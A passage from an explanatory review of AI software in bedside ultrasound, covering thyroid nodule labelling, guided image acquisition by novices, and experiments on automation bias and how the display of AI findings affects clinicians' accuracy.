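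Seeing the software's label did not improve the operators' decisions. Their biopsy recommendations were correct in 69.8% of cases before they saw it and 69.2% afterwards (the paper's results section gives 69.3%). They changed their recommendation in 11 cases, four times from wrong to right and seven times from right to wrong. Students made seven of the 11 changes. Eleven changes are too few to show whether the software did more harm than good.

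The difficulty arises partly because S-Detect estimates whether a nodule is cancer, while the doctor has to decide whether it needs a biopsy. The experts advised a biopsy for three of the four benign nodules because of their appearance and size. An operator who skipped the biopsy for one of these three because of a correct "possibly benign" result would therefore have made a mistake by the trial's standard.

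Every operator scanned the same five patients on the same machines, so the study can show that one program can give opposite answers about the same nodule. But five patients are too few to give an accuracy figure for use in a clinic. The 15% comes from about three correct labels in 20 scans of one cancer, and another cancer might have been much easier to recognise. The overall average depends just as heavily on the choice of patients. A program that called every nodule benign would have scored 80%, as would a doctor who recommended a biopsy for everyone.

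The software may have helped the trial's three junior trainees, whose recommendations improved from 60% to 71.7% correct, but with so few trainees, chance could explain the change. Several earlier studies found that S-Detect made junior doctors more accurate, but those studies mostly used images that very experienced operators had taken and selected. A clinician scanning alone should not expect the same help.

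### Novices who scan with guidance

Acquisition guidance should make the quality of the scan depend less on the operator. The best-known early test was of Caption Guidance, the first such product the FDA authorised. In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms* (Narang, Bae and colleagues, 2021), eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and then used it to scan the hearts of 240 patients. Elnaeem recounts that a panel of expert echocardiographers judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the size and function of the left ventricle, but only 57.5% adequate for assessing the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that carries blood from the lower body to the heart. The guidance was weakest for this vein, which doctors often look at when deciding whether a patient in shock needs fluid.

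A newer product did better in a trial with a similar design. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) gave eight nurses half a day of training and up to nine practice patients. The nurses then used DESKi's HeartFocus software to scan 240 patients in Bordeaux and New York. Five cardiologists reviewed the scans without knowing who had done them. They judged all the nurses' examinations adequate for assessing left ventricular size and function, right ventricular size and any significant fluid around the heart. They judged 78.3% of the nurses' examinations adequate for assessing the inferior vena cava, compared with 98.3% of the experts' examinations.

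The company paid for the HeartFocus trial and employed several of its authors. No nurses scanned without guidance, so the trial can't show how much of the success came from the software. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of acquisition guidance, reports that guided novices in randomised trials were faster or obtained more adequate images than unguided ones. The HeartFocus nurses also needed almost 24 minutes on average to record ten views, longer than a physician with an unstable patient can usually spend.

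In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts*, Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025) recruited 176 patients with shortness of breath at four sites. Nurses, respiratory therapists and medical assistants scanned eight zones of the chest with software that guided them in moving the probe and recorded clips automatically. A panel of five experts rated 98.3% of the nonexperts' examinations as diagnostic quality, and the difference from scans by lung ultrasound experts was small enough to be due to chance.

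Results from rural practice have been much less impressive. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026), ten non-experts used Caption's software to scan 181 people in Australian country towns and remote communities. Views from beside the breastbone were good enough for diagnosis in 72% of patients, and views from near the tip of the heart in 55%. Both were good enough in only 81 patients (45%). Images were poorer in patients with larger bodies and in those with high blood pressure. Doctors and more experienced users seemed to do better, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between individual operators, so a few capable people may explain it.

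Wright and colleagues suggest that their users lacked the everyday contact with sonographers and cardiologists that hospital staff have. They consider the current success rate high enough for occasional use when no sonographer is available, but not for routinely replacing one. Hospital patients can be hard to scan too. Wright and colleagues summarise an earlier study from a neurological intensive care unit, where 42 operators had a ten-minute introduction to Caption's software. About half of the parasternal long-axis views were interpretable, as were 28% of the apical two-chamber views, which show the left ventricle and left atrium. A clinician who reads that guided novices succeed 98% or 100% of the time should therefore check which patients the novices scanned and how much training and support they had.

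### An adequate image and a correct finding

These studies measured whether experts could use the pictures, but a correct diagnosis also requires a person or software to read them correctly. In the intensive-care study of ejection fraction, the software missed 12 of 27 weak hearts even though an expert did the scanning.

Capturing good images is easily confused with diagnosing from them. EBSCO, a clinical reference publisher, concluded from the lung trial that guidance may let non-experts capture good images "and diagnose pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs). But the trial's main result was about image quality, and its reference standard was an expert panel, not an independent test for that fluid. Baloescu herself said in AuntMinnie's *AI guidance leads to better LUS image acquisition by novice users* that software combining guidance with interpretation still needed testing in various everyday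 settings.

In *Implementing focused echocardiography and AI-supported analysis in a population-based survey in Lesotho*, 16 nurses and nursing assistants trained for two days and then recorded one view of the heart with an inexpensive handheld device, to look for thickening of the left ventricle's muscle. Software in Switzerland could analyse 628 of the 754 files they uploaded, but a cardiologist confirmed its result in only 514 of those 628, leaving nearly one in five unconfirmed. Some of the unconfirmed results may have needed only a correction, since the study's total of usable files is higher than the sum of its separate counts. People could still read 46 of the 126 files that the software rejected, so a rejected image is not always useless.

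### What a quality meter can and cannot approve

A quality meter estimates how close the current picture is to a good example of a standard view, whatever the clinician's reason for scanning. Wright and colleagues point out that the parasternal long-axis view is enough to estimate the ejection fraction but doesn't show every part of the ventricle's wall. The clinician can't use that view alone to determine whether a patient with chest pain has one segment that has stopped moving. To assess a leaking valve, the clinician needs colour Doppler, which shows blood flow. Wright and colleagues note that current guidance software doesn't cover it. In the lungs, a perfect picture of one zone doesn't show whether there is fluid in the other seven.

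An examination can be adequate overall even when the view the software needs is not. In the HeartFocus trial, cardiologists could assess the left ventricle in every patient because they had up to ten views, but the apical two-chamber view was adequate in only 82.5% of patients. Software that uses the two-view disc formula needs both this view and the four-chamber view, so it would have lacked adequate images in more than one patient in six. The problem grows with the number of views the software needs. In *A machine learning algorithm supports ultrasound-naïve novices*, 19 medical students used guidance to record three views of the heart. Wright and colleagues report that each view reached diagnostic quality in 58% to 86% of scans, but all three did so in only 44%.

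How a clip was captured is also a clue to its quality. HeartFocus records automatically when the picture reaches its quality threshold. Otherwise, the user can save the best clip so far or record one by hand. Trost and colleagues found that 99.7% of the automatic clips were of diagnostic quality, compared with 93.9% of the "best-effort" clips and 40.5% of those the nurses recorded by hand. The nurses probably recorded by hand mostly when a patient was difficult to scan, so the difference doesn't mean that manual recording caused the poor images. Still, if the software never captured a clip by itself, any measurement from that view needs a much closer look.

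### Before reading the output

The clinician can check the image in a few seconds, preferably before the software's finding appears and makes a poor image seem better than it is. The first thing to check is the view. An apical four-chamber view should show all four chambers, with the tip of the left ventricle at the top in the usual display, and the ventricle should be bullet-shaped. If it looks round, or if moving the probe makes it longer, the original image was foreshortened and the clinician should discard any measurement from it.

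The landmarks that the software relies on should also be visible. For an ejection fraction, these are the inner edges of the ventricle, which the clinician should be able to follow most of the way round, both when the heart is full and when it has contracted. In a commentary on the lung trial, Thom advises looking for the shadows of the ribs and then for the pleura, the lung's lining, which appears as a bright line just beneath the ribs. B-lines start at the pleura and run down the picture, so if the pleura is not visible, the clinician cannot tell whether the software is counting B-lines or some other bright streak.

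The patient, probe and user should all fall within the product's FDA-cleared use. A department can look up these limits once and keep a short list beside the machine. Elnaeem warns about people with unusual anatomy, as well as children and heavy patients. The evidence for a product can cover a narrower range than its clearance. The HeartFocus trial used a single model of handheld probe, excluded people with known chest deformities that would prevent a standard view, and did not recruit from emergency departments or intensive care units. A finding in a patient outside these limits may still be correct, but clinicians can't tell from the published figures how likely that is.

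If the finding will affect treatment, the clinician should lift the probe, find the view again and record a new clip, because rerunning the software on the same clip tests very little. For a nodule or other lump, the second image should come from a different plane if the software accepts one.

The thyroid trial gives a rough idea of what a repeat scan can catch, if we treat scans by different operators as repeats by one person. The software labelled the solid benign goitre correctly in 55% of scans, so its results on two scans would have differed about half the time, revealing the problem. It labelled the cancer correctly in only 15% of scans, so it would have labelled the cancer "possibly benign" on both scans about 72% of the time. One person repeating a scan would probably choose similar slices and see even fewer disagreements. A matching second result is therefore weak reassurance, but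 a conflicting one is a good reason to stop relying on the software for that patient.

When two good scans disagree, the clinician should record both results, such as ejection fractions of 38% and 47%, rather than keep only the one that fits the suspected diagnosis. If the patient's treatment depends on which is right, the patient needs a full echocardiogram.

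## Automation bias and overreliance

The AI can produce a wrong output even when the clinician scans correctly, as the expert's scans in intensive care showed. Often only the clinician can then stop the error from reaching the patient, and experiments in several branches of medicine show that people frequently fail to catch such errors.

### Acting on a false alarm and missing what the software did not flag

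Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the usual names for these errors, commission and omission. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite contradictory information. For example, a physician sees a ventricle squeezing vigorously but reads "reduced function" on the screen and withholds fluid from a patient in septic shock who needs it. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the software did not prompt them. For example, the software reports no B-lines, so the physician stops looking at the lungs and misses a pool of fluid above the diaphragm, which the software was not built to detect.

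Both errors also occur outside medicine and without AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and monitoring jobs made them with older automated systems, and the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

Omission errors are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. An eye-tracking study gives some idea of how they happen, though in mammography rather than at the bedside. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed the cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they fixed their eyes on those cases less often and for less time. This suggests that many of them searched less, rather than seeing the cancer and dismissing it.

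### How it differs from trust, anchoring and under-reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) draw on a review of 22 experiments to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A doctor on a night shift may distrust the software but follow it because there is nobody else to ask, and a colleague who trusts it may still check every tracing. A department therefore can't use a trust questionnaire to find out whether its staff catch wrong outputs.

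Anchoring is the tendency of later estimates to shift toward the first number seen. If a physician would have judged an ejection fraction to be 55% by eye, but says 47% after seeing 42% on the screen, the displayed number has anchored the estimate. A colleague's guess could have had the same effect. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* gives an example from outside medicine, in which a label such as "AI content: 87%" may shape a teacher's view of an essay before the teacher has read it closely.

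Some of what experiments record as automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made people less accurate whether or not it had the AI label. A bedside clinician therefore gets little protection from consulting a colleague who has already seen the software's answer, because the colleague may defer to it too.

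Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means ignoring the machine when its judgement is better than one's own. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion and discusses it alongside automation bias. The same person can show both, as in the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists underweighted the algorithm and also double-counted its evidence.

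### A novice who follows a better reader

Automation bias is hardest to distinguish from sensible deference. Suppose a novice and a program each classify heart function as normal or weak on the same 100 scans. The novice classifies 70 correctly and the program 85.

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice right | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Novice wrong | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

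A novice who always follows the software gains 23 correct answers and loses 8, so their score rises from 70 to 85. In one of those 8 scans, for example, the heart is normal and the novice would have read it correctly, but the software labels it "reduced function" and the novice accepts that finding.

Calling this overreliance seems too harsh, though many researchers would do so because the traditional definition that Raees and Papangelis describe covers any acceptance of wrong advice. Overreliance means following the machine when it is worse than one's own judgement, and over the 100 scans it is better. It is worse on this scan, but the novice can act on that only if something in the clip or the patient reveals the error. Otherwise, following the machine was a sound decision, even though it turned out badly.

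Automation bias here means accepting an automated output over contrary evidence. A novice does this if they can see that the heart walls are moving well, or that the view is foreshortened, but drop the objection because the output contradicts it. Someone who never looks at the clip is in much the same position, since a glance would have revealed the contrary evidence.

Novices may struggle to apply this test because they often don't know which of their doubts deserve attention. A beginner who overrules the software whenever something looks odd may lose more of the 23 gains than they recover of the 8 losses. They can still act on problems that are easy to confirm, such as a round ventricle or an outline that leaves the wall. Catching half of the 8 errors this way, without rejecting any right answers, would bring the score to 89.

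Clinicians who defer to the software also need evidence that it interprets scans better than they do for this kind of patient. A figure of 85% from an outpatient clinic doesn't justify deferring to the software in intensive care.

The table also shows how an experiment can mislead. If researchers tested the novice only on the 15 scans that the software got wrong, the number of correct answers would fall from 8 to none, even though the same habit of following the software raises the novice's score across all 100 scans. Experiments with wrong suggestions measure how readily people accept an error, but a department also needs to know how often errors occur to estimate the harm.

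### Counting changes of mind

To measure reliance, researchers usually ask for a judgement, show the software's output and then ask again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure like this. On a yes/no question, the informative cases are those where the person and the software initially disagree.

| First judgement | Software | Final judgement | What happened |
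|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The software corrected the clinician |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The software misled the clinician |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician rejected bad advice |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows in which the clinician switched to the right answer, and relative self-reliance is the share in the next two rows in which the clinician kept the right answer. A clinician who always follows the software scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second. Simpler measures, such as the share of answers that match the software's, can't distinguish good switches from bad ones.

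Counting how often experts switch their answers after seeing AI advice can understate automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include cases in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so the advice could not have misled them. The rate must be higher among cases in which the expert was right and the advice was wrong. The reported rate stayed near 7% under time pressure, although the resulting errors were larger.

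Counting every match with a wrong AI output as automation bias can overstate the problem, because the clinician may have made the same error without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, counts a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI whose displayed prediction was wrong 120 times. Their diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 cases. They had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of the 93, and had changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in the other 12.

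The AI was safe in that study mainly because it was seldom wrong. Only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong, compared with 477 that went from wrong to right. But at most 39 of the 120 diagnoses made with a wrong prediction could have been right without the AI, so when the prediction was wrong, pathologists who had the right answer gave it up at least three times in ten.

In ultrasound, the live thyroid trial recorded changes of decision in the same way, but there were too few to draw conclusions from. Li and Wang recommend that clinical services also record the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and review harmful changes as well as helpful ones.

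When the output is a number, a clinician can move part of the way towards it. Researchers measure the move as

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a clinician estimates that a woman is 28 weeks pregnant, the software estimates 32, and the clinician settles on 31. The weight of advice is (31 − 28) / (32 − 28), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the software, 1 means they adopted its estimate, and 0.5 means they chose the midpoint.

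The weight measures how much the automated estimate influenced the clinician, but not whether it made the final estimate more accurate. Revising from 28 weeks to 31 cuts the error from four weeks to one if the pregnancy was at 32 weeks, but introduces a three-week error if it was at 28. The formula is also unreliable when the clinician's initial estimate is close to the automated one, because it divides by the difference between them, which is then near zero.

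The right weight depends on who is better at the task. If neither party's errors lean in one direction and the two sets of errors are independent, the most accurate average gives the software a weight of

σc² / (σc² + σs²),

where σc is the typical size of the clinician's errors and σs that of the software's. For a novice who is typically off by 14 days and software that is typically off by 8, this is 196/260, or 0.75. The novice who moved from 28 to 31 weeks therefore did exactly the right thing. For an expert who is typically off by 6 days, the right weight is 36/100, or 0.36, and the same move would be overreliance. A gap of four weeks should also make either of them suspicious. With the novice's errors and bell-shaped curves, a gap that large would occur in only about one pregnancy in 12, so it makes sense to look for a mistake in the scan or the dates before averaging anything.

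Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticize reliance measures in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, arguing that clinicians seldom simply accept or reject a recommendation and that wrong advice can still lead to a useful step, such as a further test. If a false "reduced function" finding prompts a physician to record a better clip, it has done no harm, even if the physician briefly believed it. Their argument is reasonable for ultrasound, where a second look is quick and noninvasive, but weaker when the further step is invasive or the patient has to wait for it.

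Clinicians who change their reading after seeing the AI's may also do so for different reasons, which the change alone doesn't show. When radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their reading of a mammogram, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but the distinction is useful at the bedside. After the AI flags a finding, clinicians can ask themselves what they now see that they had missed. If they see nothing new, they are relying on the flag alone.

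### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in imaging, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, but the researchers supplied wrong ones for 12 of the other 40.

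| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Out of 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists rated between two and three correctly on average, and very experienced ones between five and six. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to accept a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the breast was.

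The fall of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists probably overstates the harm the suggestions did. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms alone. Their 80% on the other mammograms includes help from correct suggestions, and their unaided figure was probably lower. The training round also gave readers good reason to think the system was reliable, and the 30% error rate afterwards is much higher than a department would tolerate. Even so, a very experienced radiologist's unaided accuracy must be well above 45.5%, and experience evidently reduced the problem without removing it.

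Measuring clinicians' unaided accuracy on the same cases solves the first of these problems. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports this baseline for diagnoses in cases where the AI was wrong. Clinicians were right 63% of the time alone and 53% of the time with the AI's output. This 10-point loss matters, but it is much smaller than the drop researchers find when they compare clinicians' accuracy after right and wrong suggestions.

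### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used real errors from a commercial product. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 magnetic resonance scans. Each read every scan once with the software's markings and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one false aneurysm, usually a loop in a vessel or a harmless widening where a branch leaves it.

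The three least experienced radiologists had at most a year of practice with brain scans. They rated 19 of 30 falsely flagged spots as certainly normal without the software but 7 with it, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three board-certified radiologists in the middle group gave that rating 18 times without the software and 14 times with it, a difference that chance could explain. The three neuroradiologists gave it 19 times either way.

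These figures are better evidence of automation bias than a count of matches, because most of the ratings that rose with the software were for arteries that the same reader had confidently called normal without it. But the beginners also found all of the aneurysms with the software, compared with 69% alone. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Whether the higher sensitivity is worth a possible loss of specificity depends on which test follows a flag. An extra MRI costs money and causes worry, while an invasive angiogram can injure the patient.

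It is encouraging that the neuroradiologists held steady, but there were only three of them, and the very experienced readers in the mammography experiment still showed considerable automation bias. The tasks also differ, because a radiologist can follow a suspicious vessel through neighbouring slices and see that it is a loop, while a reader choosing between two adjacent categories of suspicion has less to check. If this explains the different results, experts are safest when they can check the software's finding against the image.

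False alarms would be much commoner in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and that software has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Out of 1,000 patients, it would then correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 162, so about one flag in ten would be right. (The paper says one in nine, apparently because it divides true alarms by false ones instead of by all alarms.)

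Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a flag even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Acting on a false alarm in this way looks like automation bias, but the doctor doesn't believe the alarm, so better training in reading images would not change the behaviour. Many of the readers assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to miss very few aneurysms, which would lead to omission errors, but the study included no cases in which the software missed one.

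### Thirteen physicians and 750 fetal images

The largest recent experiment in ultrasound shows a big benefit but doesn't establish how much overreliance came with it. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, tested Sonio Suspect, an FDA-cleared program that checks fetal images for eight abnormal findings in the brain, chest and abdomen. These include a missing corpus callosum, the band that joins the two halves of the brain, and great vessels that leave the heart in the wrong position. The readers interpreted stored still images and did no scanning, so this was not a bedside study.

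Thirteen American physicians took part: six obstetrician-gynaecologists, five specialists in high-risk pregnancy and two radiologists. Each read all 750 images twice, once alone and once with the software, at least 28 days apart. An expert panel had judged that 250 of the images showed one of the eight findings.

| | Alone | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 80.7% | 87.9% |
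| AUC | 0.689 | 0.909 |
| Agreement between readers (1 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Time per image | 40 seconds | 23 seconds |

On average, a physician found about 136 of the 250 abnormalities alone and 221 with help. Sensitivity rose for every physician, by 18 to 66 percentage points. Specificity rose for ten physicians and fell by at most 5 points for the other three.

Part of this gain may come from the study's design. The researchers did not tell the readers which eight findings the software covered. In the unaided round, physicians had to consider anything that might be wrong with the fetus. In the assisted round, the screen showed the one or two findings relevant to that view, with the software's verdict on each. A third round with a plain checklist would have shown how much the list alone helped. Morisset and colleagues also note that isolated stills are harder to read than a full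 examination with moving images, so physicians in practice probably miss fewer than 46% of such findings. Several of the researchers work for Sonio, which makes the software. An independent team would have more reason to try a design that might show a smaller benefit, though the affiliation doesn't make the results wrong.

The software disagreed with the experts in 12% of cases. According to the paper, readers followed it in 70% of its false negatives and 76% of its false positives, but some of the related figures don't add up. The paper classes 26% of the software's errors as false negatives and 64% as false positives, which leaves 10% unexplained. It also gives the share of false positives that readers did not follow as 30%, which together with the 76% makes 106%. Elsewhere it gives the share that readers corrected as 23% and as 24%. The 24% fits the 76%, so the 30% is probably a mistake,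 but the details of this analysis deserve less confidence than the main results.

Readers went along with the software's wrong outputs 70% and 76% of the time, but the software didn't necessarily mislead them, because they might have made many of the same errors unaided. Readers working alone missed 46% of all the abnormalities, and the ones that the software missed were probably harder than average. Unaided readers might have missed 60% or 70% of those, in which case the software's failure to flag them caused few additional misses.

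The false positives are more worrying. Readers alone wrongly reported a finding in about 19% of normal cases. If the software did not contribute to the errors, unaided readers would have to misread the cases in which it raised false alarms about four times as often as normal cases in general. Some of that difference is plausible, since both readers and software can misread a healthy heart that looks unusual, and a few of the false alarms may have been real abnormalities that the experts missed. These explanations still seem unlikely to account for the whole difference, so many of the readers probably reported findings that they would not have reported alone. Because every physician also read every image unaided, the researchers could check this by counting how many of these wrong answers replaced correct ones.

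Morisset and colleagues interpret the corrected errors as a sign of synergy, in which the AI prompts readers to look again, but a physician who rejects a false alarm may simply have known the answer. The readers' final accuracy was about 88%, the same as the software's agreement with the experts. If both figures count the same cases, the readers must have rejected about as many right outputs as wrong ones, which would mean that they became as accurate as the software but no more accurate.

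The breakdown by finding is more helpful to users of this product than the averages. Readers often corrected false alarms about the balance of the two ventricles and about organs on the wrong side of the body, both of which are fairly easy to check once flagged. They seldom corrected false alarms about the position of the great vessels, so a flag about the great vessels needs another view or a specialist's review before anyone tells the parents.

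### Evidence of benefit at the bedside

The evidence from live use is smaller but closer to the clinician's situation. Phung, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical benefit of AI-assisted lung ultrasound in a resource-limited intensive care unit*, built a tool that identifies A-lines (a normal pattern), separate B-lines, merged B-lines, solid lung and fluid around the lung in real time. They tested it in Vietnam, where very few doctors specialise in lung ultrasound.

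Fourteen non-expert clinicians scanned seven patients with dengue shock at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, after an hour of training with the AI software. Researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to scan with or without the software, and an expert scanned the same patients within two hours. The clinicians interpreted 68.1% of their clips correctly without the software and 93.4% with it. The median time to interpret a clip fell from 12.1 seconds to 5.0, and median confidence rose from 3 to 4 on a four-point scale. The largest gain was in recognising merged B-lines, which the clinicians did 6% of the time without the software and 92% with it.

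The study included only seven patients, all with the same disease, so these percentages could be quite different in another intensive care unit. It also doesn't show what the clinicians did when the tool was wrong. Faster reading and greater confidence help when the tool is right, but a clinician who spends five seconds on a clip and feels certain is also less likely to notice when the tool is wrong.

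In an earlier stage of the same project, 57 non-experts read stored clips. Their overall accuracy rose from 68.9% to 82.9% with the tool, but their accuracy for separate B-lines fell from 63% to 59%. Phung and colleagues attribute this mainly to the display, which often named both separate and merged B-lines for the same clip and left the user to choose. The fall is small and may be due to chance. If it is real, a tool that improves accuracy overall can still make users less accurate on a particular finding, and B-lines are among the findings bedside clinicians most often look for.

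Most of the 14 clinicians liked the tool, but ten still wanted an expert to review their reading. This was reasonable, because they had become much more accurate but not necessarily better at spotting errors.

Larger trials outside ultrasound also suggest that accurate software can do more good than harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial in which AI-supported reading of mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Colonoscopy is a closer parallel to a bedside scan because the doctor steers the camera while the software marks possible polyps. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Neither trial measured deaths from cancer.

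Sánchez fairly rates the evidence of harm from wrong suggestions as weaker, since it comes from single or design-limited studies. But the two bodies of evidence are compatible. A screening trial averages over thousands of outputs, most of them right, while a mammography experiment with planted errors measures what happens when the output is wrong. Automation bias can be strong in those cases and the software can still help patients overall, just as the novice gained 23 answers and lost 8.

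### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have measured those moments during a live scan. Elnaeem reports that no experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they were scanning, and that the controlled evidence on automation bias comes from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. A brief search of PubMed and preprints found no newer experiment of this kind. The thyroid trial is the closest, because its operators scanned real people and encountered real errors, but it had only five patients and did not introduce errors deliberately.

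It is hard to predict what such an experiment would find. Elnaeem points out that a person holding the probe can get another view or repeat a measurement, which should make a wrong output easier to catch. A radiologist reading a stored image can't do either. On the other hand, scanning takes attention, and the operator is often in a hurry. The operator also chooses the image, so someone expecting a weak heart may stop at the view that makes it look weak, and a matching result from the software will then feel like confirmation.

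To test overreliance, researchers could show clinicians false findings about volunteers who have already had a full echocardiogram, and reveal the truth before anyone leaves the room. They can't do this with patients whose treatment depends on the scan. Each clinician would also need to judge without the software, or the result would have the same weakness as the mammography figures. Researchers would have to show correct and incorrect outputs for the same patients in random order, so that the incorrect ones were not all for hearts that are difficult to assess.

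Choosing the error rate for such a study is difficult. If wrong outputs are as rare as users would hope, say 5%, then 20 clinicians who each scan 20 people will see only 20 errors in total. Raising the rate to 30% would produce 120, but the clinicians may become more suspicious than they would be at work. A sensible compromise would be to test both rates and record the final answer and whether the clinician moved the probe again after the output appeared. This would show whether clinicians use the chance to take another look, which experiments with stored images don't offer.

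## How the finding is shown

Two handheld scanners could run the same network on the breathless man's heart and give the physician very different chances of catching a mistake, depending on how they display the result. One shows "42%" when the clip ends and copies the number into the chart. The other displays its result only after the physician has entered their own estimate. It shows a range and the outline used to calculate it, and saves nothing until the physician confirms it. Before buying a device, a department can ask when the output appears, whether it is a number, a category or an overlay, whether the screen shows uncertainty, whether the software can withhold a result, and whether the value enters the report by default.

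### Before or after a first judgement

In sequential reading, the clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI output. In concurrent reading, the clinician sees the output together with the images. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) compared the two using stored breast ultrasound images, not at the bedside.

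Three breast radiologists judged 500 lesions that biopsy or a year's follow-up had shown to be benign or malignant. The software gave each lesion a score between 0 and 1 and placed it in one of four categories, from "benign" to "malignant". In the first session, the radiologists estimated the chance of cancer unaided, then saw the output and estimated again. Four weeks later, they read 450 of the lesions with the output on the screen from the start. This is concurrent reading, although Barinov and colleagues call it "independent". The software alone had an AUC of 0.865.

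| Radiologist | AUC alone | AUC with sequential reading | AUC with concurrent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

All three radiologists improved significantly with concurrent reading, and none did with sequential reading. The difference between the two arrangements is less clear than these results suggest, because the researchers compared each only with unaided reading, and the third radiologist got most of the benefit either way. On average, the gain from sequential reading was about half the gain from concurrent reading.

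The order of the sessions may explain part of the difference. Everyone did the sequential session first, so by the second they had already seen the software's answer for 500 lesions and may have learned to trust it. Some of the paper's authors work for Koios Medical, which makes the software. The experiment shows that the order can matter, but with only three readers and a program from 2018, it can't show how much it matters with a current product.

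Concurrent reading also made the radiologists' readings more alike. Any two radiologists who could see the output agreed with each other more closely than any one of them agreed with their own unaided reading from four weeks earlier. Consistency is useful to a department, but two clinicians who have read the same output no longer provide independent opinions.

### Which order suits which reader

Barinov and colleagues suspect that people who have already formed an opinion resist a recommendation that contradicts it. Earlier comparisons found little difference between showing the software's output before and after readers formed an opinion, but mostly for software that marks places to look. Readers can add those places to their own list at either point. Most bedside outputs are verdicts, such as "reduced function", and a reader who has already reached a different verdict must abandon it to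 accept the software's.

Resistance to the software limited the radiologists' performance in this experiment because the software was better than all three of them. Copying its score would have given a better result than any in the table. The same resistance protects patients when the software is less accurate than the clinician.

Whether sequential or concurrent reading works better can depend on the clinician's skill. In the previous section's example, the novice is right on 70 of 100 scans and the software on 85. They disagree on 31 scans, and the software is right on 23 of those. Suppose that clinicians who commit to an answer first switch to the software's answer in half of their disagreements, that those who read concurrently end up with its answer in 80%, and that neither group can tell when the software is right. The novice would then average 82 correct with concurrent reading and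 77.5 with sequential reading. An expert who is right on 90 scans might disagree with the same software on 17 and be right on 11 of those. That expert would average 86 with concurrent reading and 87.5 with sequential reading.

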